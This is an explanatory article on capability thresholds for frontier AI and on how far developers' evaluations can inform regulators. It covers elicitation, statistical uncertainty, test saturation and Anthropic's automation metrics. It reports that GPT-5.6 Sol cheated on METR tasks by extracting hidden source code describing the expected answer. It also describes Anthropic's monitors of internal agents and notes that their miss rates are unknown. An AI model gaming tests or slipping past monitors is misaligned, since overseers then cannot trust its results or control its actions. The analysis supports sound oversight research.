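# Can AI Developers' Capability Measurements Inform Thresholds Set by Regulators?

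## What is a capability threshold, and what does setting one involve?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which extra duties or safeguards begin to apply to an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The term is used in the governance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. For example, Anthropic, one of the companies that train frontier models ("developers" from here on), sets a threshold for chemical and biological weapons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use such weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic commits to maintaining protections for models that cross it, including filters on dangerous requests and security controls.

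A regulator that wants to attach duties to dangerous models has to know which models are dangerous. Developers already have their own thresholds and tests, but they also have a financial interest in the results. The United States and the European Union have yet to settle whether a regulator can use developers' measurements without also letting them control the standard.

### How developers measure capability

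A capability evaluation is a test or study of what a model can do, rather than what it usually does or what harm results. A simple example is a set of questions on practical biology research that a computer can mark. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort to make a model show its full ability through prompting, tools or further training. For example, a model may score much higher if the tester lets it reason step by step before it answers.

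An uplift study is a more expensive evaluation that uses an experiment to compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Researchers might ask two groups of novices to work through a simulated laboratory procedure, give only one group access to the model, and compare how many in each group succeed.

In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, distinguishes three common approaches to assessing capabilities. In a relative capability assessment, the developer compares a new model with one it has already assessed. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model already judged safe enough to release, the developer infers that the new one is acceptable too. In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify a skill whose absence stops most would-be attackers, such as competence at the laboratory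 bench, and the developer tests whether the model can supply it. A threat simulation assessment covers a large part of an attack scenario from end to end, often as an uplift study.

Each approach can support a finding of low risk, but on different assumptions. The comparison with an older model depends on how sound the earlier judgement about that model was. A bottleneck assessment depends on the experts having found the real obstacle. Threat simulation doesn't require that assumption, but it takes more time and more people, and the strength of its evidence depends on how closely the simulation resembles a real threat. The Forum describes a rough progression from less to more resource-intensive methods as a model's abilities grow, though in practice developers often run several at once.

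### What goes into a threshold

Even a short threshold involves several choices. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that studies AI capabilities, quotes OpenAI's "High" level for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches this level if it gives meaningful help to a novice, someone with only a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known threat. The baseline is unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI therefore chose a kind of user, a kind of harm, a baseline and an amount of help, which it describes as "meaningful".

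Changing any one of them can change the answer for the same model. A developer that compares its new model with last year's models, rather than with a world without them, will find less added danger each time, even as the total danger grows. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes many company thresholds for making this comparison. It adds that they often don't specify the user, so a reader can't tell whether "able to automate an attack" means when used by a beginner or by an expert.

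Thresholds also differ in form. Microsoft uses verbal descriptions of low, medium, high and critical risk because it considers them more flexible while understanding is still immature. xAI and Magic rely much more on test scores. Anthropic's threshold for the automation of AI research is based partly on the pace of progress. One way to cross it is for the rate at which AI improves to double, with the automation of research plausibly a substantial cause.

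A compute threshold, which is set as a number of arithmetic operations used in training (FLOP), avoids most of these choices. The EU's AI Act, for instance, puts general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in a class with heavier duties. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that training compute is easy to measure and that developers can forecast it before training starts, but that it is a very imperfect proxy for danger. The paper recommends using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and letting capability thresholds trigger the safeguards.

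A developer's safety framework is a published policy that ties capability thresholds to safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of such frameworks as "if-then commitments". For example, if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices with weapons of mass destruction, then the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use.

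### Four tasks, and who might do them

Applying a threshold involves four tasks: designing the test, running it, setting the threshold, and deciding whether a given model has crossed it, which is called the determination here. Under a safety framework, the developer usually does all four itself, so they are easy to treat as a single act.

A cyber example shows how they differ. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) draws on a test in which an AI agent attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. A government that wanted to base a rule on this kind of test could divide the work as follows (the division and the pass mark are invented for illustration).

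| Task | What it involves | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the test | Building the network and fixing what counts as completing each step | A university or government laboratory |
| Running the test | Connecting the model to tools, setting its time and computing budget, recording how far it gets | The developer, or an outside evaluator (an organisation that is neither developer nor regulator) |
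| Setting the threshold | Stating the result at which duties begin, say all 32 steps without human help in three attempts out of ten | A legislature or regulator |
| Making the determination | Deciding from the evidence whether this model has reached that level | An independent panel |

The determination requires judgment even when the other three are in place. Suppose the model finishes the attack twice in ten attempts, and a reviewer notices that the tester allowed only an hour for each attempt. Somebody has to decide whether two successes count as a pass or are a sign of weak elicitation.

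Control of one task also affects the others. Whoever designs the test can make the rule laxer by making the steps harder, without changing the wording of the threshold. The tester can do the same by using a smaller computing budget. A regulator that only writes the threshold may therefore control less than it appears to.

The thresholds now in force leave even more to the later stages. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for cyber if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Neither company's wording specifies a test. As Anterola and colleagues point out, a model could meet OpenAI's description but not yet Google DeepMind's, because the first concerns what the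 model can do and the second concerns the harm that would result. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

### Measuring ability and judging acceptable risk

A capability threshold combines a factual question about how many steps of an attack a model can complete with a value judgement about how much added risk of cyberattack a society should accept. No test can settle the value judgement, and even the factual question may be hard to answer. The technical wording of a threshold tends to hide the value judgement.

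The cyber model in Anterola and colleagues' paper helps to pull them apart again. For any one route of attack, they calculate expected yearly harm as

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the figure with the model available minus the figure without it, added up over all routes. With made-up numbers: criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million, for a total of $100 million. If a new model raises the success rate to 3% and changes nothing else, the added harm is $50 million a year.

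A capability evaluation mainly helps estimate P, and only indirectly, because success on a simulated network is not a direct estimate of success in real crime. The other quantities depend on how many attackers there are, what they want and how well their victims defend themselves. Koessler and colleagues note that developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence on hostile groups and on society's weak points. Even a developer with perfect tests would therefore lack some of the information needed to estimate risk. The public data are also rough. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they present many of their other inputs as their own illustrative assumptions.

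Even if everyone accepted the figure of $50 million, somebody would still have to decide whether it was too much. Koessler and colleagues say this decision involves three trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how far the cost of safeguards should count, and whether to err towards caution or permissiveness when the estimates are uncertain. Other industries set risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Thresholds vary widely even for the same harm. One survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion across industries and countries. Better measurement would not eliminate this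 gap, because much of it reflects how much risk different authorities were willing to accept.

In aviation, a public body, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. In frontier AI, developers write the capability thresholds, which mostly stand in for an explicit statement of acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues propose that companies instead state the acceptable risk first, then model how capabilities could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold where the estimated risk would become too high. They would let the risk estimates inform that choice but not dictate it, because the estimates are still unreliable.

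Setting a threshold involves a value judgement, and so can deciding whether a model has crossed it. In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, or that further testing would show it had, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. The test results alone did not require this, because the developers also had to decide how much doubt was enough to act on.

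### How developers came to write thresholds first

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by mid-2024. No regulator was using capability thresholds at that point.

Governments then encouraged the practice. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), which the document archive AGORA reproduces. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to explain how they had chosen them, and to assess whether their models had breached them. The companies would set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK Government's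 *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

Four more companies later joined the sixteen. In its latest full count, from December 2025, METR found twelve companies with published frameworks. Nine of the frameworks contain capability thresholds, and eight state conditions under which the company would halt development. Some signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had still not published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents.

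Companies can still revise their own frameworks. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023. Until February 2026, the policy listed cyber operations as a possible danger for which Anthropic had yet to work out a threshold. Version 3.0 dropped the category without setting one. Although the frameworks are voluntary, the research centre GovAI describes them in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

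### Where people disagree

One view is that developers should define the thresholds themselves because they know their models best. The Frontier Model Forum describes broadly this practice, in which each developer specifies the capabilities that would be intolerable without safeguards and then assesses its own models against them.

Others would have developers supply the evidence and governments decide. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define how much risk is acceptable, an argument about authority rather than technical skill. Anthropic's position is close to this. It writes that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and which of those cases are adequate.

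The most sceptical view is that developers' measurements are too compromised to rely on at all. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) makes a similar but milder criticism, that the frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. Anterola and colleagues object that companies often rely on private internal tests, which outsiders can hardly verify. If they are right, having a public body set the threshold and decide whether a model has crossed it would not be enough, because the problem would already lie in how developers design and run the tests.

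## What do developers see before anyone else?

Every new model starts as an unreleased model, which the developer uses internally but has not made available to the public. Nobody else can test the model during this period, so even a regulator that distrusts the developer's tests has no others to use.

During training, the developer can test intermediate versions of the model, and it records what the model learned from and how quickly it improved. Once employees start working with the model, the developer also has logs of that work, which can be very large. *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, in Financial Express, reports that by August 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) were working about six times as many hours as the Anthropic employees who directed them, and 19 times as many in the company's research teams.

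Developers can also ask their staff what has changed. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and held 53 long interviews, according to its *Societal Impacts* page. Finally, developers have the computing power for large tests. In one Anthropic experiment, agents spent 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute on a single open problem in AI safety. Many outsiders could afford to run such a test once, but a developer can repeat it on each new version of a model.

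### Access, data and skill

Early access, data and measurement skill are separate advantages, although discussions of developers' expertise often merge them.

Early access mostly gives developers a head start, which ends when they release the model or let an outsider test it. Their advantage in data lasts longer, because releasing a model doesn't release the records of how people inside the company used it.

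*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's 2026 account of its own progress, describes an experiment that depended on such records. Anthropic searched its researchers' sessions with Claude, its family of models, and picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the tested model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 won 64%.

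Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments where the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so this result does not mean that the newer model has better judgement than the researchers. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Even with full access to the models, an outsider could not have run either test without the session records, and outsiders rarely get such data. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

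Developers have less of a monopoly on measurement skill. To show how fast models are improving, Anthropic cites a measure that METR designed and runs, the length of task a model can complete half the time. The scale behind Anthropic's September 2026 figures, discussed below, also came from outside the company.

Access and data also don't guarantee a good measurement. In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development (R&D). The model had already reached the top of the range on most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

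The distinction matters to a regulator because each advantage has a different remedy. A law can require a developer to give testers access to a model or hand over records, but the regulator still needs people who know how to use that access and those records.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described it as "strikingly capable" at computer security. When a user directed it to, the model could find zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write exploits, code that uses a flaw to attack a system.

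SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026) reports that earlier models could identify flaws but rarely exploit them. An attacker using a model that only finds flaws must still do the expert work of exploiting them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's testers were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and join them into a complete one.

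Anthropic knew about these abilities before the public did. In its announcement, it wrote that it had spent "the past few weeks" using the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, many of them critical. Most outsiders could not try the model even after the announcement, because Anthropic limited access to selected organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure, under a defensive programme called Project Glasswing.

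Several groups could check parts of the claim. A software company that received a report of a flaw could reproduce the flaw in its own product, and Glasswing's members could run the model themselves. The online notes *Epoch AI* report that METR and the research organisation Epoch AI tested the model before its release. METR found that it could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. This is good evidence that the model is very capable, but it concerns the length of tasks, not the number of flaws a model can find in a browser.

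In April, most people had to take the scale of Anthropic's discovery on trust. Anthropic said on its *Frontier Red Team* page that over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, and that publishing the details would be irresponsible. That is a good reason for secrecy, because attackers could have used the details. Outsiders can check more of such a claim as software companies fix the flaws and disclose them.

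A threshold that applies only when a developer releases a model to the public would have missed Mythos Preview while only Anthropic knew how dangerous it was. Anthropic was using the model to find flaws weeks before announcing it, and never intended the April launch as a general release.

### Anthropic's measurements of its own automation

Outsiders can detect cyber abilities by testing the finished model, but they have a harder time telling whether AI is speeding up AI development, which several safety frameworks treat as a danger in itself. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data consist mainly of scores on standard tests, which may not reflect how far real research has been automated.

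Anthropic published some of its internal evidence in *When AI builds itself*. Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase as of May 2026. In the second quarter of the year, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

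Better productivity estimates would not settle how much faster AI progresses. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, disputes this, guessing that progress would already double if AI made labour about five times faster. The two estimates imply very different levels of danger from similar data.

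In September 2026, Anthropic published a more systematic set of figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The figures cover the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents, and the allocation of computing power.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) provides the scale for the first of these. O*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, which economists use to study automation. Epoch AI found the database's descriptions too broad for AI research, so it listed more than sixty tasks of its own, such as watching a training run for problems, and rated each from 0 to 5. Anthropic uses the same levels and calls them AL0 to AL5.

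| Level | What AI does in the task |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful |
| AL1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up or polishing a write-up |
| AL2 (assists) | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a human mostly drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 (collaborates) | Does large parts under close human direction |
| AL4 (leads) | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a human supervises, corrects and approves |
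| AL5 (autonomous) | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

To apply the scale, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, including Slack messages. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 at the most detailed level, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports. Claude then investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

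On this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at AL3 or above. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that none of the measured work had reached AL5.

The 26% is the share of work that Claude leads, not a measure of how much faster the work gets done. Suppose it were a share of working time, and that Claude reduced this time to nothing while all other work took as long as before. The whole would then take 74% of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). If Claude also halved the time needed for everything else, the work would be 2.7 times as fast, but the share that Claude leads would still be 26%.

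The scale has only six steps, so Claude can improve at a task for months without the task changing level, and then one more small improvement can move it into AL4. If many tasks were near the top of AL3 in February, the rise to 26% since then would look more sudden than the change in Claude's abilities.

The ratings could also be wrong. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of today's tasks would miss. In Anthropic's version, Claude judges how much Claude contributed. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Park (2026), in a Korean-language summary for the PyTorchKR forum, says that outside checking of this figure would require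 a common method and a test of the judging model by a third party or by another company's model.

#### Oversight and computing power

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks all of their actions before they take effect. That month, it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Humans see about 50 of the most serious.

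These figures show how much activity passes through the monitors, but not how much bad behaviour the monitors miss. A block rate of one in 47,000 could mean that the agents rarely do anything dangerous, or that the monitor rarely catches it when they do. To find out which, a tester would have to deliberately make agents misbehave and count how often the monitor catches them. Park lists the detection rate for known misbehaviour and independent attempts to defeat the system as the evidence outsiders would need.

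From July 13 to 20, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power used for the AI-driven part of that research. Anthropic describes both figures as conservative estimates. They do not measure the company's whole safety effort, because some safety research needs many skilled people and little computing power. They also depend on which projects Anthropic counts as safety work, and one week may not be typical. An outsider could test the classification by obtaining the definitions and re-sorting a random sample of the projects.

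### Google DeepMind's different answer

In October 2026, a month after Anthropic published its figures, Google DeepMind's model safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) gives the main figures.

Google DeepMind combines the results of 92 tests into an internal index of how capable its Gemini models are. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 1, 2026, and by 0.118 afterwards. The later rate is about 30% higher, but the difference is not statistically significant. Half a year of scores may be too little to detect a real speed-up of that size, so the result doesn't show that the pace stayed the same. The model Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. The company also surveyed 12 senior leaders and specialists,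 and it rated the risk from AI-accelerated research as low for now.

Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview with the Financial Times the following month. He named AI's role in improving its successors as a driver of the recent leap in the company's models, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). The two statements may be compatible, since Google had released several more models by then, and AI can contribute to progress without measurably accelerating it. But neither Mathur's article nor Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports any measurement from the interview that would explain the change in tone.

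The two companies' figures cannot show which has automated more of its research, because they measure different things. By September, Google DeepMind had handed 11.9% of its requests to add code entirely to agents, up from 7.5% in April, while about 88% of changes still needed human editing. Anthropic's figure of 26% is more than twice as high as 11.9%, but Anthropic counted research tasks of many kinds, while Google DeepMind counted code changes. If an agent wrote a change and a human then corrected it, the change would fall within Google DeepMind's 88%. At Anthropic, the same work could count as AL4, because that level allows for human corrections.

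Measures of capability are also hard to compare. Anthropic adapted a public index from Epoch AI, adding hundreds of mostly internal tests, and the resulting scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Companies can also be selective when comparing their own models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, criticises Google DeepMind for comparing Argon sometimes with one older Gemini model and sometimes with another, so that Argon always comes out ahead.

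Common definitions would help. Chan and colleagues propose several metrics for tracking automation and its effects, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital, which would include computing power, rather than labour. Until developers count the same things, a regulator's single numerical threshold for research automation would amount to a different rule for each of them.

### What developers cannot see

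Developers lack the intelligence that governments hold on hostile groups, some of it classified. Anthropic could discover that Mythos Preview was able to attack a web browser, but not which groups were planning such attacks or what was stopping them. Without that information, a bottleneck assessment may test for a skill that attackers already have and miss the one they lack.

Developers also miss much of what happens after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, but it usually cannot follow what a user does with code after copying it elsewhere. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people can run the model on their own machines, and the company has no logs of that use. If victims of a cyberattack report it, they tell the police or an insurer, and they may not know whether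 the attacker used AI.

Finally, developers cannot see their rivals' unreleased models, which affects their estimates of how much risk a new model adds, because that depends partly on what other models can already do. Companies guard this knowledge even when they give evaluators access to it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

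A public body with access to models from several companies can get a wider view. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combined two years of results to show how those systems were changing. No developer can make that comparison for models that its competitors have not yet released.

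## How accurate are developers' capability measurements?

A developer with full access to its model and no wish to bias the result can still measure the model badly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, borrows two standards from the social sciences for judging such measurements. Validity is how well a measure reflects what the tester wants to know about. Reliability is how consistent the results are, for instance when different people measure the same model.

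Kasirzadeh applied the standards of validity and reliability to the first version of Anthropic's policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) with increasingly strict safeguards. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so Anthropic inferred it from test scores and from experts' attempts to make the model behave dangerously. The levels are valid if they track the real risk, and reliable if different evaluators would put the same model at the same level.

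A measurement can give consistent results without measuring the real danger well, and vice versa. A multiple-choice biology test gives nearly the same score each time, but it may be a poor guide to whether a novice could grow a virus. Having experts watch novices work in a laboratory comes closer to measuring the real danger, but two groups of experts may disagree about what they saw.

Capability measurements can depend heavily on the test tasks and the software that runs them. In January 2026, METR changed the software behind its time horizon, which measures capability by task length, and replaced the test tasks with a larger set (METR, 2026). Although the models had not changed, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55% and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, while the estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

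### A score just below the threshold

Suppose a regulator sets a threshold at 50 tasks out of 100, and a model solves 45. The 100 tasks are only a sample of the many that a tester could have written, and another sample might have suited the model better or worse. If we treat them as a random sample, the standard error is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.05, or 5 tasks in 100

and the 95% confidence interval is 45 plus or minus about 10, so it runs from about 35 to 55. The threshold lies inside it. A model that could solve exactly half of all such tasks would still score 45 or lower about 18% of the time.

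Suppose the developer then gives the model better tools and more time, and it solves 55 tasks. The new interval runs from about 45 to 65, so chance could still put the score on either side of the threshold. But the threshold concerns what the model can do, and the second test shows that the first understated the model's ability. In a third test, the model might solve a few more tasks.

Using more tasks would reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but not the error from weak elicitation. If the model had solved 450 of 1,000 tasks, the interval would have run from about 42% to 48%, entirely below the threshold, but better tools could still have raised the score to 55%.

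A tester has to allow for both errors before calling a model safely below the threshold of 50. If better elicitation might add ten points, the model would have to score about 30, because ten more points would take it to 40, and the interval around 40 ends just short of 50. The ten-point allowance is a judgement, since no formula gives it.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, an experienced tester, handles elicitation. METR first tries out tools and settings on a small set of tasks and fixes failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. The sets are separate because tuning the tools on the final tasks could raise the score without finding any general ability. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, and even then METR cannot rule out that someone will find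 a better method. Kasirzadeh points out that users can also strengthen a model after its release, by building software around it or letting it compute for longer. A correct determination can therefore go out of date even if the model itself doesn't change.

#### When the model cheats

Testers must also decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

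| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Too far beyond the range of the tasks to be reliable |

Each choice has some merit. A model that breaks into the marking system has shown real skill, but not the skill the task was written to measure. Discarding such attempts avoids having to decide whether they count as successes, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

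METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. If a regulator had set a threshold at, say, 24 hours, whether the model crossed it would have depended on a scoring rule that the regulator may never have considered.

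### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when models score so close to the top that their scores no longer show which model is stronger. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview shows what happens as a test nears saturation.

To estimate a time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then fits a curve to the model's results that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

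METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or longer. One more success or failure on those five tasks changes the model's success rate on them by 20 percentage points. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

This estimate would still have been useful to a regulator with a low threshold. If extra duties began at four hours, Mythos Preview would clearly have met the threshold, but if they began at 40 hours, about a working week, it could have been far below the threshold or well above it. A nearly saturated test can show that a model has passed a low threshold but cannot rule out that it has passed a high one, and developers mostly use these tests to rule capabilities out.

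The intervals were wide even before models reached the limit. METR (2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the top is about 11 times the bottom. The trend across many models is steadier than any single estimate, but deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold requires an estimate for that model.

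Longer tasks would help, but someone has to spend days on each one to measure how long it takes a human. New tasks also have to be produced quickly. METR introduced its larger set in January 2026, and its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already described the set as nearly saturated.

Developers' own tests also become saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests in February. In July, Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the tests were fully saturated and that he saw no sign of a fix. A developer whose tests are saturated has to rely more on people's judgement.

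### What Anthropic's staff survey could show

In May 2026 METR explained why it gave little weight to the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding tools. The lowest answer available to the 16 respondents was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. Because Anthropic was using the answers to support a claim that the risk was very low, METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

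Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up selectively with people whose answers implied more risk. If someone had misread the question and underrated the model, that mistake would have stayed in the results.

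METR also objected to the survey's framing, which made it easy for staff to infer the answer the company expected. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and it opened by stating that staff's answers were a main input on whether the model had reached that level. The introduction to the table with the crucial question described the capabilities as ones "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

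METR treated the small sample as a minor issue, but it also limits the result. If the 16 had been a random sample of a large staff and all of them had said no, up to about 17% of the whole staff could still have said yes. At 17%, there would be about a 5% chance of drawing 16 people who all said no (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05).

Anthropic reasoned that if the model couldn't fully automate research, the risk from automated research was low. METR disputed this inference, replying that AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while humans only chose the direction, and that this might already speed up progress dramatically. Even if the survey had measured perfectly whether the model could fully replace researchers, it could have missed that danger.

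METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion without this outside evidence. A regulator making a determination before release would not have the evidence from public use.

According to METR, Anthropic's reply dealt mostly with how the survey was reported. Anthropic had written that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five people it contacted had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements in the question, so it issued a second version of its review that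 took these changes into account. Both versions include METR's doubts about the survey's design.

### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

METR doubted the survey partly because of an experiment it had run. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source programmers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, according to METR (2026).

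The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. In August of that year, METR began a second trial with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). Among the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated an overall speed-up of 6%.

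Both intervals include zero, and METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than these estimates. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited it. The trial was therefore losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Bowley (2026) warns in *METR's developer productivity research* against posts that present the 18% as a finding that AI raises productivity.

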